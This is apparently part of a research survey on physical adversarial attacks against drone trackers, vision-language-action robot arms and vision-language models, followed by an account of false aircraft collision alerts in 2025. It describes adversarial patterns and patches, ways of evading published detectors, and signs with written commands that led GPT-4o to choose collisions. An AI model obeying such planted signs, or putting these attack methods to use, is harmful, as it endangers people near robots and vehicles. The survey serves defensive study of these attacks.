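The researchers first attacked four trackers with full knowledge of each: MixFormer, which uses the newer transformer design, and three versions of an older tracker called SiamRPN. On recorded video, the progressive patterns succeeded 53.6% of the time on average across a range of requirements for box size and confidence, compared with 36.0% for an umbrella printed with a photograph of the target. With a person and a place not used to design the patterns, the rates were 34.0% for the patterns and 12.6% for the photographs.

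Video cannot show whether the drone would keep approaching, because each movement changes what the camera sees next. The team therefore built its own drone. For safety, an experimenter carried it towards the umbrella instead of flying it, and stopped when the box had returned to its original size. The runs began at seven distances between 6 and 12 metres.

Every run ended within 9 metres, which the researchers took as the range of a net gun, but several had started within 9 metres. Half a metre, close enough to hit the drone with the umbrella, is a more informative threshold. Both progressive patterns brought the drone that close in every run. The four ordinary patterns never did, as the formula predicts for a pattern on which the tracker selects a part of fixed size.

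The commercial drones did fly. Their software is secret, so these were transfer attacks, with ten flights for each model.

| Drone | Starting distance | Ended within 9 m | Ended within 6 m | Ended within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 8 of 10 |

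Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

UC Irvine (2026), the researchers' university, accurately announced successful attacks on all three drones, but the successes were of different kinds. The Mini 4 Pro closed at least half the distance to the umbrella in three flights but never came within half a metre of it. The two lighter drones had to cover only about 1.5 metres to get that close. Xie and colleagues suspect that the lighter models lack checks on the tracker that the Mini 4 Pro has, but the starting distance could also explain much of the difference. A drone that goes from 2 metres to half a metre has closed three quarters of the distance. The same proportion would leave the Mini 4 Pro 3 metres away, so it might have avoided a crash even without better protection.

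Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, but it worked on all three. Its pattern was an ordinary one designed on MixFormer, and it looks somewhat like a standing person. Ordinary patterns also transferred better than progressive ones in tests between the open trackers, with average success rates of 13.1% and 4.0%. An attacker who doesn't know the tracker may therefore have to settle for a pattern that stops working partway. A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones in ten tests, so covering the person is not enough. In simulation, the attack weakened as the umbrella turned away from the camera and lost much of its effect at about 30 degrees.

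The researchers informed both manufacturers before publication. According to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), an article on Military.com, DJI confirmed receiving the findings but would not comment on the uses described, "as our products are not intended for military purposes". The article reports no reply from HoverAir.

### How harmless steps add up

A hypothetical drone follows people at a distance of 10 metres. Its speed limit is 2 metres per second and it issues a new command ten times a second, so no command can move it more than 20 centimetres. A 20-centimetre move towards a person 10 metres away is harmless, and so is the next one, from 9.8 metres.

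Suppose the drone approaches at 1 metre per second for each metre the target seems too far away, up to its limit of 2 metres per second. If a progressive pattern makes the target seem 12 metres away however close the drone really is, the drone flies at full speed throughout.

| Time | True distance | Perceived distance | Perceived ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m | 12 m | 1.2 |
| 2 s | 6 m | 12 m | 2 |
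| 4 s | 2 m | 12 m | 6 |
| 4.75 s | 0.5 m | 12 m | 24 |

The drone closes the gap in less than five seconds, using 48 permitted commands. By the end, the perceived distance is wrong by a factor of 24, but the box has stayed the same size throughout, about 17% below the software's target. The readings match those from a person walking briskly away at 2 metres per second with the drone unable to catch up.

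With an ordinary pattern that always doubles the perceived distance, the drone would slow down after the 6-metre mark and settle at 5 metres. How close the drone gets depends on how the error changes during the approach, which a test on single images cannot measure.

A lower speed limit does not change where the drone ends up. At 1 metre per second, the invented drone would take 9.5 seconds to get within half a metre of the umbrella. A screen recording of one attack on the Mini 4 Pro shows it moving forwards at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5, a combined speed of about 5.6 metres per second, at which the invented drone would take 1.7 seconds. The extra time is of little use unless an operator is watching and can take over.

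In general, if each command lasts a time Δ*t* and the speed limit is *v*, then after *n* commands

> total approach *≤ n × v × Δt*.

The designer chooses *v* and Δ*t*, but the attacker influences *n* by keeping the umbrella open. Limiting each action therefore doesn't limit the combined effect of a sequence of permitted actions.

This affects the condition from the first section, that a menu is enough if every action is tolerable in every state where the attacker can act. All of the drone's commands are tolerable at 10 metres, but "forwards" is not at half a metre. An attacker who can at first act only in safe states can use the drone's permitted commands to bring it into an unsafe one. The condition therefore has to cover every state that such a sequence of commands can lead to, which for a following drone includes a collision. The movements add up because each step leaves the drone a little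 closer. The problem does not arise where the system returns to its starting state after each action.

Only the last few steps are dangerous, so blocking those would be enough, but the drone needs some way to identify them.

### Alarms that look for inconsistencies

Xie and colleagues tested three published defences that look for inconsistencies as signs of an attack. PercepGuard checks whether the box has the shape and movement of a pedestrian. It flagged 60.7% of the original attacks, but only 2.8% once the researchers designed the patterns to produce a box with human proportions.

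VOGUES compares the tracker's box with the output of a separate object detector and checks whether the body's pose changes as a person's would. Patterns adapted to this defence lowered its alarm rate from 88.8% to 52.4%. An ordinary umbrella set off the alarm 66.3% of the time, more often than the adapted patterns did, so an operator who relied on VOGUES would have a drone that often stops following when someone opens an umbrella.

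VisionGuard looks for unusual changes in the drone's own motion. In a simulator, the attack did not trigger it at any threshold tested, even at settings where normal tracking did. This is weak evidence because the test used a single attack sequence along a straight line. The result is plausible, though, because the drone moves as it would if the person were really walking away, so there may be nothing unusual to detect.

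The adapted patterns remained effective. Their success rates on video fell by at most about ten percentage points, and rose for one tracker. But these tests used known trackers, and the researchers did not test the adapted patterns on commercial drones. They also knew of no certified defence for this kind of tracker.

### Rules that limit the approach

None of those defences limits how close the drone may come. Xie and colleagues did not test a minimum-distance rule, an independent range sensor or a cap on the total distance the drone may approach. The results below are inferences from the control loop, applied to the invented drone.

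Suppose a rule forbids flying forwards when the target is less than 3 metres away, and takes its distance from the same bounding box as the controller. The rule would never block the drone during the attack, because the drone flies forwards only when the perceived distance is more than 10 metres. Any false reading that draws the drone in therefore also satisfies the rule. The rule would help against ordinary faults, such as a controller that overshoots, but it adds no protection against this attack.

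Real designs take their safety distances from a camera. The drone in *Active Face Frontalization using Commodity Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) gets its visual cues from an on-board camera. It follows a person using the height and centre of the box, and uses a depth estimate to stay at least 1.5 metres away. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a more formal safety filter, which keeps a minimum distance between aircraft and gets the other aircraft's position from visual detections. Even a mathematically sound filter can fail to protect anyone if the attacker controls the distance that goes into it. Estimating distance from the same picture by a second method would make the attack harder, because the attacker would have to mislead both methods, but the results for VOGUES suggest that this is possible.

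The 3-metre rule could instead take its distance from a forward-facing rangefinder, which the pattern cannot influence. The umbrella is a solid object, so the sensor measures its true distance whatever the tracker reports. If a drone flying at the speed limit needs a tenth of a second to react and can slow down by 4 metres per second every second, it travels another 0.7 metres and stops 2.3 metres from the umbrella. At 5.6 metres per second it would need about 4.5 metres to stop, and would hit the umbrella. The rule therefore depends on the speed limit, which was nearly useless by itself. More advanced controllers take speed into account continuously. For example, *Control Barrier Function Based UAV Safety Controller* (Panja, Hoagg and Baidya, 2023) presents one that changes a pursuing drone's commands as little as possible while preventing a collision. A later section examines this type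 of state-dependent shield.

A minimum distance of 3 metres prevents a collision but not capture by a net gun from 9 metres away. A drone that normally follows at 2 metres is within range of a net before any attack begins, and no minimum distance can change that unless the drone follows from farther away. Xie and colleagues used 6 metres as a threshold because, at that range, another published attack can use projected light to mislead the paired cameras that some drones use to avoid obstacles. They did not carry out this second attack, but if the independent sensor is a pair of cameras, an umbrella could bring the drone close enough for the attacker to mislead that sensor too. The minimum distance should therefore be greater than the range at which anyone can tamper with the sensor that enforces it.

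Not every drone has such a sensor. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reports that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors, so a software update could not give that model an independent rule. It also suggests checking the camera against depth sensors or other instruments, but this is an opinion, not a tested remedy.

A cap on total approach could work without a range sensor, because the drone can measure its own travel by satellite positioning or motion sensors, which the umbrella does not affect. If the invented drone needed its operator's permission after every 5 metres of forward flight, the attack would stall at 5 metres. However, a drone following a person who really walked away at 1.4 metres per second would also reach that limit in under four seconds. The distance flown does not indicate whether the gap has closed or the person has moved, and a cap on the gap itself would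 require a range sensor to measure the distance to the person reliably. A cap on travel therefore suits a drone that watches a fixed place, such as a gate, far better than one that follows a runner.

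## Robots run by vision-language models: patches and printed commands

The follow-me drones used a neural network only to find their target, and simpler software turned the result into flight commands. Many newer robots instead use a single network, called a *vision-language-action model*, which takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the black bowl", and outputs the robot's next movement. Other robots keep separate control software but use a general vision-language model, the kind that answers questions about pictures in a chatbot, to choose between a few manoeuvres. Attacks on vision-language-action models mostly use abstract patterns, while attacks on robots that use a general model to choose manoeuvres can use ordinary words on a sign.

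### How a picture becomes a movement

Most of the patch experiments below involve OpenVLA, an openly available model, or versions derived from it. Its image encoder turns the camera picture into a series of vectors, and a second component converts them into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes the picture together with the instruction, and its output becomes a command for the arm. Each command has seven parts: three changes of position, three changes of rotation, and whether the gripper is open or closed.

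Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, explain how the model chooses the first six parts. Its designers split the range of each part into 256 equal bins, and the model picks one bin from each range, much as a language model picks the next word of a sentence. The bins form a menu of

> *256⁶ × 2 ≈ 563 trillion* possible commands.

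The model can only pick commands on this list, whatever is in front of the camera, so the reachability guarantee holds. Neighbouring bins produce almost the same movement, so an attacker has to shift the choice by many bins to change the movement much. Each command moves the arm only a little, but the movements add up, as they did for the drone.

Another family of models, which includes π0 and its successor π0.5, uses *flow matching*. The model starts from random numbers and adjusts them in ten steps until they form a short sequence of movements. At each step, it uses the picture and the instruction to calculate the direction of the adjustment. The results can take any value in a range instead of falling into a fixed number of bins, but the controller can still limit each movement.

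Neither menu rules out much harm. A useful arm must be able to reach across a table and open and close its gripper, and those movements are enough to knock over a kettle or drop a glass.

### Patches that make an arm fail

In a paper presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, Wang, Han and colleagues designed patches with three goals. The first was to push the arm as far as possible from the correct movement, and the second was to send it in the wrong direction. The third was to force chosen parts of the command to a fixed value. The experiments used zero, which means no movement along that axis.

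The paper tests two sets of patches on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks in four groups, with 500 attempts per group. One set of patches was designed on simulated images and the other on recordings of real robots. The paper labels the second set "physical", but the results for both sets come from simulation.

| Patch | Tasks failed, patch designed on simulated images | Tasks failed, patch designed on real recordings |
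|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Largest deviation, all three position changes | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong direction | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| No change of position | 100% | 86.6% |

Random noise had little effect, which shows that the designed patterns cause the failures, not the covering of part of the picture. This evidence is much clearer than in Bouzidi and colleagues' tests of driving planners, where a random patch often counted as a successful attack.

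The team also tested one of the patches on a real industrial arm with a single fixed webcam. In 100 trials of grasping, placing and handling objects, the attack succeeded just over 43% of the time. With that many trials, the true rate could be from about 33% to 53%. If some of those tasks would have failed without the patch, as almost a quarter did in simulation, the patch's effect was smaller than the 43% suggests. Even so, a printed pattern that stops a robot from doing its job this often would be a serious problem in a factory.

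A task can fail without causing harm, though. In the simulations, an arm that ran out of time counted as a failure whether it had swung into something or hovered over the table. One patch designed for large deviations changed the arm's movement by an average of 21% of the largest possible error. A simpler attack, which only pushed the model away from the correct bin, changed it by 14.1%. Both produced a failure rate of 99.8%, so that rate is a poor measure of how violently the arm moved. The researchers saw erratic movements on the real arm and considered them dangerous to people nearby, but the 43% counts unsuccessful tasks, not collisions or injuries.

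### Patches for an unknown model

These patches only had to transfer between versions of OpenVLA, which is relatively easy. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a CVPR 2026 paper, Lu, Yu and colleagues tried to design patches that also work on models the attacker has never seen. They used OpenVLA as the surrogate and a patch covering about 5% of the picture. The table shows how often the target models completed their tasks, again in simulation.

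| Target model | No patch | Patch designed on simulated images | Patch designed on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft, one model for all tasks | 98.3% | 5.8% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-oft, a separate model for each group of tasks | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The attack works well on OpenVLA-oft, a retrained version of OpenVLA. It has little effect on π0, which has a different design and different training data. The paper describes the patches as transferring consistently across models, but the strong results are all for models closely related to the one used to design the patches. Those results matter in practice because adapting a published model for a company's own robot does not make it safe from patches designed on the original.

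Lu and colleagues also attacked a real robot whose model they treated as unknown. The robot failed all nine trials, three on each of three tasks. Nine trials are too few for a precise estimate, and the result is surprising given the simulations, where even OpenVLA-oft still completed many of its tasks when attacked with patches designed on real recordings. The paper gives reasons to expect weaker attacks on real robots. Real scenes are more cluttered and their images more blurred, and a real arm smooths out its movements, which partly compensates for wrong commands. The 43% from the larger test is therefore a better guide, although it concerns a different patch.

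### A gripper that closes too early

Flow matching may not protect a robot, despite the weak results on π0. Tae and Lee (2026) argue in *DRIFT* that its apparent robustness was largely an illusion, because earlier attacks ignored how these models build up a movement. An error in the first of the ten steps carries through the other nine and can grow.

Tae and Lee's patch covers about 2% of the picture from a camera on the robot's wrist and would be 2 to 3 centimetres wide on a real gripper. Designed with full knowledge of π0, the patch made that model fail at 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete, compared with 3.7% for a random patch. On π0.5, a patch with four times the area raised the failure rate to 99.3%. All these tests were simulations in which software pasted the patch into the picture at the same place every time, and Tae and Lee did not print it. An attacker would have to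 stick such a patch to a real robot's gripper, which requires more access than leaving a poster in the room.

The robot failed by taking a permitted action at the wrong moment. In five recorded runs without the patch, π0 closed the gripper after about 46 control steps on average, when it had reached the bowl. With the patch, it closed the gripper within the first seven steps every time, then moved the arm without ever approaching the bowl. Tae and Lee call this a "phantom grasp". No list of allowed commands could have prevented it, because the robot must be allowed to close its gripper to pick anything up.

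The patches transferred poorly between the two models. A patch designed on π0 made π0.5 fail at 0.4% of tasks, and a larger one raised that to 8.9%. A patch designed on π0.5 made π0 fail 24.7% of the time. Keeping a model secret might therefore help for now, but both of these models are publicly available, so an attacker already has full knowledge of the model in any robot that runs an unmodified copy.

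Compressing the camera picture as a JPEG at medium quality or lower, which discards fine detail, nearly eliminated the attack on three of the four groups of tasks. On the longest tasks, the patch still made 16% to 21% fail. When Tae and Lee redesigned the patch to account for the compression, its success rate rose from 2% to 28.7%. This fits the history of defences that NIST describes, although the redesigned patch was still far less effective than the original was on an undefended robot.

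### Doing nothing as an attack

An attacker may be able to make a robot stop, which is also an obvious response when the robot's perception is doubtful. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) altered camera pictures so that the model would output "do nothing" or end its sequence of movements at once. They knew the model in full but not the user's instruction, so each picture had to work with many instructions.

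The attack succeeded 95.4% of the time on OpenVLA, 73.3% on SpatialVLA, which also outputs movements as tokens, and 59.8% on π0. Random noise of the same strength had no effect on SpatialVLA or π0 and froze OpenVLA 8.3% of the time. The attack made tiny changes to the whole picture, so an attacker would have to interfere with the camera feed. It was tested on images from the LIBERO simulations, and the results do not show that a printed patch could do the same. Wang, Han and colleagues came closer to a physical version with patches meant to keep the arm from changing position. These patches often made the simulated arm fail its task, but a failed task does not prove that the arm stood still.

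*FreezeVLA* gives a good reason why freezing could last longer than other attacks. A wrong movement changes the camera's view, and the altered picture may not work from the new angle, but a frozen robot's view stays the same. If an attack works on 76% of views, the average success rate in the paper, and each movement creates an independent new view, the attack would work on ten views in a row only about 6% of the time. An attack that freezes the robot at the first view needs to work only once, and its effect then lasts until the scene changes.

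Whether this is dangerous depends on what the robot was doing. An arm that stops above an empty table causes a delay, but one that stops while holding a pan over a flame or halfway through a surgical procedure can cause serious harm. Doing nothing might therefore be a safe option for a robot that sorts parcels, but not for one that helps patients out of bed.

A frozen robot can also look like one that has finished its task or is waiting for an instruction, so nobody may notice for some time. A timer that calls a person when a task takes too long would address this. The timer would have to keep running until something other than the model, such as a scale under the bowl or a person, confirmed that the task was complete. Otherwise the attacker could use a pattern in front of the camera to make the model report success, which would stop the timer.

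### From failure to a chosen action

Most of these attacks stop the robot from doing its job but don't control what it does instead. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to cause a specific wrong action, such as handing a knife to someone who had asked for an apple. They attacked models that write out intermediate reasoning, such as a list of subtasks or the position of the object to grasp, before the robot moves. They hid the attack pattern in ordinary-looking objects such as a tablecloth, and printed it on paper for a test on a real robot.

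The attack exploits a conflict between the user's instruction and the model's own reasoning. To see which controls the robot's movement, Huang and colleagues gave models the reasoning for one task and the instruction for another. GraspVLA, which normally completes 94.2% of its tasks, followed the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never followed the instruction. Another model, MolmoAct, completed the task in the reasoning 12.9% of the time and the task in the instruction 16.3% of the time. A correct instruction from the user therefore gives a model like GraspVLA little protection against an attacker who can change its reasoning through the camera.

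### Written orders and short menus

An attacker may not need a special pattern if the model can read. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put signs with ordinary words into the scene and tested whether a vision-language model would act on them. They did not need access to the model's internals, but they knew the prompt that described its task and could send it test pictures. A later section covers similar attacks that hide instructions for software agents in web pages.

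The menus in these experiments were very short. In an emergency, a drone's model had to choose between two rooftops, one empty and one crowded. A driving model chose a manoeuvre such as braking, turning left or going straight. In a drone search for a police car, the model answered yes or no to whether each car was the target. The models could explain their choices in free text, but an attack counted as successful only if the model made the choice the attacker wanted.

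The researchers tested GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, and InternVL2.5, a smaller open one. For the first three rows below, they digitally inserted the signs into pictures they had not used to design them. For the last two rows, they printed the signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic car that had another vehicle directly in its way.

| Task | Options | GPT-4o, without and with the sign | InternVL2.5, without and with the sign |
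|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | Left or right roof | 0% and 71.4% | 21.9% and 52.2% |
| Driving | Short list of manoeuvres | 2.1% and 81.9% | 33.1% and 51.3% |
| Tracking | Yes or no | 0% and 91.0% | 15.0% and 66.5% |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | Commands such as stop or continue | 4.3% and 87.8% | 17.4% and 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the route | Commands such as stop or continue | 4.3% and 92.5% | 17.4% and 42.1% |

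The figures without a sign show how often the model made the attacker's choice by mistake. They matter most for InternVL2.5, which already chose the attacker's manoeuvre in a third of the driving pictures, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely made such mistakes, and nearly all of its wrong choices are due to the signs. (The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 95.5% for tracking, but its main results for that task reach only 92.5%.)

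The robotic car results measure how often the model gave a wrong command when shown photographs, not how often the car crashed. The correct command was always to stop, so a car that carried out the wrong ones would have driven into the vehicle ahead. Burbano and colleagues tested a full control loop only for drone landing, in a flight simulator. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. With a sign marking the debris-covered roof as safe, it landed there in 92% of runs, even though its height and angle kept changing.

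In its explanation for one test with the robotic car, GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead, read the sign on it and noted that driving forwards could cause a collision. It still chose to go forwards because the sign suggested that this was safe. In another test, it obeyed the attacker's sign instead of a real stop sign. Ordinary sign-recognition software would have ignored the attacker's sign.

Short menus gave no protection here, and in the landing task the short menu helps the attacker. With only two roofs to choose from, anything that makes the model reject the correct one makes it choose the dangerous one. A third option, such as hovering until a person decides, would help if the model or a gate chose it whenever the evidence conflicted, but a drone with a nearly empty battery can hover only briefly.

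Words also seem to work better than patterns on these models. Burbano and colleagues designed a conventional patch for the landing task and tested it on LLaVA, another open model. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and 40% of the time when it covered 64%. The comparison is rough because the signs and the patch had different targets, but a patch that covers most of the picture is impractical.

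It is also unclear whether newer models would resist the signs. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's higher rates on unfamiliar pictures to its better text recognition. If they are right, improving text recognition alone would make the problem worse. A model that is better at judging which signs to obey could be safer, but the researchers did not test one.

### Why filtering out text is not enough

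The obvious defence is to blur all text in the image before the model receives it. This might work well for the landing task, because a drone can usually recognise an empty roof without reading anything. Blurring would hide the occasional warning sign, but it would also hide a false claim that a crowded roof is safe.

The other two tasks depend on reading. A car has to obey stop signs, temporary speed limits and road workers' handheld signs. A drone looking for a particular police force's car has to read the name on the side. In one test, because a police car had no visible markings, GPT-4o would not confirm that it belonged to the Santa Cruz police. It then accepted a civilian sports car that the researchers had labelled "POLICE SANTA CRUZ". Blurring the text would have prevented that mistake, but would also have made a properly marked patrol car impossible to identify.

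A more selective filter that looked only for instructions would miss the words on the sports car, which are not an instruction, and "safe to land", which is a statement about the roof. Both have the same form as honest signs, and the model cannot use the wording to determine who put them up. Lists of suspicious phrases would also need to cover many languages, since signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English misled GPT-4o too.

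Another possibility is for the robot to accept instructions only from known people. Burbano and colleagues point out that this can work in a closed setting, such as a home where a device obeys only the residents, but not on a public road, where a car may need to follow directions from a road worker it has never seen. They conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate for its surroundings and task. That is sensible, but if the same model makes that judgement from the same picture, the attacker can try to influence the judgement too.

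A gate with a trusted input would be more reliable for some of these decisions. A rangefinder could block the command to go forwards while an obstacle is close ahead, whatever is printed on the sign. A downward-facing depth sensor could reject a roof covered in debris. Neither sensor could identify which police force owns a car, so the tracking task would need different evidence, such as an authenticated radio signal from the car.

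### Filters on the robot's movements

Engineers have begun to add gates of this kind to vision-language-action models. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, present a filter called AEGIS, which adjusts the model's movements just before the arm carries them out. It uses a *control barrier function*, a formula *h* that is positive when the robot is in a safe state and zero at the edge of danger. In AEGIS, *h* is based on the distance between an egg-shaped envelope around the gripper and another around an obstacle. If *u* is the movement and *u*₀ is the one the model chose, the filter picks

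> the *u* closest to *u*₀ for which *dh/dt ≥ −α(h)*.

The function α determines how quickly the arm may use up its remaining margin. Suppose *h* is the distance to the obstacle and α(*h*) is 2*h* per second. The arm may then approach at up to 100 centimetres per second when it is 50 centimetres away, at up to 10 when it is 5 centimetres away, and not at all when the distance is zero. If the model's movement meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

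Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on π0.5 in 1,600 simulated runs, with everyday objects placed near the target or in the arm's path. They report that the filter improved the rate of avoiding obstacles by more than 50% without reducing task success, which rose by nearly 10%. They also proved that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified the obstacle correctly and the envelope completely encloses it.

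An attacker would target that condition. AEGIS finds the obstacle by giving a camera picture and the instruction to a vision-language model, which names the single most dangerous object. A detector then draws a box around that object in the same picture. The system measures distances with depth data, partly from a second viewpoint, and a printed pattern would not easily change those measurements. But the picture determines which object the system measures. If a patch makes the model name the wrong object or shifts the box, the filter will keep the gripper away from the wrong place. In the example above, if the filter places an obstacle at 50 centimetres when it is really at 5, the arm could approach at about ten times the safe speed.

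The filter would do better against the patch on the gripper from *DRIFT*, because that patch alters the wrist camera's picture and AEGIS detects obstacles with a different camera. As long as the patch does not also interfere with detection through that second camera, the filter should prevent collisions with the obstacle it has identified. This is an inference from the two designs, since the obstacle tests did not include an attacker.

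*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a filter guided by the robot model's own attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the picture counts. A patch might mislead such a filter by drawing attention to itself. When Tae and Lee analysed one task in which π0 had to pick up a bowl, 28% to 33% of the attention linked to the word "bowl" in the wrist camera's picture fell on the patch, compared with 1.7% on the same area without it. The filter would need testing against patches before anyone could rely on it.

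Even with perfect information about obstacles, a collision filter blocks only collisions. It would not stop the phantom grasp, because closing the gripper in empty space does not bring the arm closer to anything. It would also let the robot carry a knife to someone along the same clear path as an apple. A frozen robot meets the condition too, because *dh/dt* is zero when neither the arm nor the obstacle moves, and zero is always allowed in a safe state. Some filters cover more than geometry, and *Your Model Already Knows* cites one by Brunke and colleagues that enforces constraints based on what objects are. But a robot has to know which object is the knife to apply such a rule, and it usually learns that from a camera.

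Simpler limits can work without the camera. An arm's joint sensors measure where the gripper is, so a controller can keep it inside a fixed space above a table and below a fixed speed, whatever the model perceives. Shields, covered in a later section, extend this idea to changing situations. A fixed boundary protects people outside it even when a patch or sign fools the model, but someone who reaches in to take an apple still depends on the robot to choose the right object.

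## Aircraft collision warnings triggered by false traffic

Airliners have combined a short menu of actions with height-based limits on its use since the 1990s. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots when another aircraft is about to come dangerously close, and orders them to climb, descend or otherwise adjust their vertical speed. It applies fixed rules to distances and altitudes that it obtains by radio. In March 2025, radio signals led it to give orders about aircraft that did not exist. Because TCAS contains no neural network, the episode is not evidence about the weaknesses of neural networks, but it does provide evidence from scheduled flights, rather than a simulator, about what a fixed menu does under false perception.

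### Orders that pilots follow at once

TCAS sends radio queries to the *transponders* of nearby aircraft, devices that answer automatically. The delay before an answer arrives gives the other aircraft's distance, and the answer itself contains its altitude. By comparing successive answers, TCAS works out how fast the two aircraft are closing and estimates the time left before they are nearest to each other:

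> *τ = distance / closing speed*.

An introductory booklet from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists the values of τ that trigger alerts. Between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground, a *traffic advisory* comes at 25 seconds and a *resolution advisory* at 15, provided the two aircraft are also close in altitude or soon will be. When aircraft converge slowly, τ stays large even if they are very close, so TCAS also uses a fixed distance threshold, which is 0.2 nautical miles (about 370 metres) for resolution advisories in this height band.

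A traffic advisory only prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft, while a resolution advisory gives them an order. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) lists a menu of twelve such orders, including "climb", "descend", "level off", and stronger and reversed versions of the first two, but no turns. To choose a direction, TCAS calculates how far apart the aircraft would pass if the pilot climbed or descended, and normally picks the option that leaves more room. Traffic above therefore tends to produce "descend".

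Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, even if it contradicts an air traffic controller. There is good reason for this, since pilots manoeuvred against the order on their display in a near miss over Japan in 2001 and a fatal collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. According to the booklet, safety studies put the number of near mid-air collisions with TCAS at less than a tenth of the number without it.

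But the rule also removes a safeguard. Unlike a driver who sees a false speed limit on the dashboard, a flight crew may not have time to find out whether an advisory is false, the FAA warns. Crews may disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the aircraft that caused it and keep clear of it. The second exception doesn't help with false traffic, because there is no aircraft to see.

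### Three hours of alerts near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board, so pilots approaching the airport on 1 March had good reason to take collision warnings seriously. From about 6:10 to 9:10 that morning, local time, TCAS units on a series of airliners reported traffic close above them. *Unknown Target*, a paper by Longo, Ratto and colleagues for the 2026 NDSS conference, gives the most detailed reconstruction. It combines recordings of pilots and controllers with the data that aircraft broadcast automatically during a resolution advisory.

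The airliners were descending along the Potomac River towards the runway. Crews reported receiving orders to descend when they were at roughly 1,200 feet, and the broadcast data confirm the direction. FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025) quotes a recording in which one crew told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us". No pilot reported seeing another aircraft, although controllers had cleared at least two flights for a visual approach, which requires about three miles of visibility. Controllers saw no conflicting traffic on radar either, and the FAA later stated that there was none, according to AirlineGeeks' *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts* (2025).

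Of the 110 messages that the airliners broadcast about the false traffic, 106 put it at 2,300 feet on a standard pressure scale, which read about 350 feet higher than the pilots' altimeters that morning. Its median distance was 0.2 nautical miles, the fixed distance at which TCAS issues an order (a resolution advisory) at that height. Hoag and Sirigu, in *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, an analysis for the flight-tracking company Aireon, noted that the area normally has fewer than three resolution advisories a month.

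Three crews abandoned their landings just after receiving an order. This is a routine manoeuvre, but it sends an aircraft back into crowded airspace, and Longo and colleagues warn that many at once could overload the controllers. They mention no injuries from that morning. The signals, whatever their source, had the effect of an appearing attack, because they triggered "descend" orders that were on the menu but that no real situation called for.

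Two published counts of the alerts both give the figure ten, but one counts advisories and the other counts aircraft. In April 2025, two senior members of the U.S. House of Representatives wrote to the government about ten resolution advisories and three abandoned landings in the first week of March. Their letter includes Coast Guard aircraft. Longo and colleagues count ten airliners on a single morning, of which eight received resolution advisories and two received only traffic advisories.

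The paper is also slightly inconsistent, because an appendix lists eleven airliners, nine of them with resolution advisories. The extra one is flight JIA5197, whose crew's remarks are taken in the main text to be about traffic advisories. Eight is probably the best figure for the airliners that received resolution advisories that morning, since the voice recordings and the broadcast data both support it.

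### What sent the signals

Officials blamed counter-drone equipment. In late March, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing such equipment improperly near the airport. According to FlightGlobal, he said that the Navy had used the same radio band as TCAS. Funk (2025) reported in *Secret Service anti-drone test accidentally sent D.C. flights urgent cockpit alerts* that the FAA had warned against this. The Secret Service told FLYING that it "did not conduct any drone system testing in the National Capital Region" that day. The Navy did not respond to the magazine.

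The congressional letter, sent about two weeks after Cruz's remarks, is more specific. It draws on a briefing from the FAA, which had analyzed radio signals and traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. The FAA said that the Secret Service had operated the system outside the agreed limits and had not given notice of switching it on. The members of Congress also asked whether this was a test or a response to a possible drone. The distinction matters because the Secret Service's denial, taken literally, rules out a test but not other uses of the equipment. The official account had not changed by February 2026, when *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* (Shepardson, 2026) attributed the alerts to testing by the Secret Service and the Navy, citing the FAA and Cruz.

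Longo and colleagues worked by elimination. Faulty equipment was unlikely, because the airliners came from two manufacturers and dated from 2004 to 2021, yet all had the same problem within three hours. A real aircraft so close should have been visible to the pilots and on radar. A ground transmitter that answered like a normal transponder did not fit either, because the researchers drew a circle around each airliner, with a radius equal to the greatest distance its TCAS had measured, and the circles had no point in common.

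They concluded that a ground transmitter had probably sent false replies that made it seem closer than it was, creating a "ghost" aircraft near each airliner. In a shielded enclosure, they showed that false replies could make a transmitter appear about 1.9 kilometres closer than it was. Hoag and Sirigu also considered a ground transmitter possible but did not rule out a real aircraft.

The researchers then estimated that the transmitter's most likely location was about 890 metres from the centre of P-56B, a small area of restricted airspace around the vice president's residence. The paper gives the restricted area a likelihood of 94.1%, but this compares the area with the single most likely spot, and does not mean there was a 94.1% chance that the transmitter was inside. The paper also reports that data from two airliners would have narrowed the search to 4.3 square kilometres, but that is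 a 33% confidence region, so by the method's estimate the transmitter was twice as likely to be outside it as inside.

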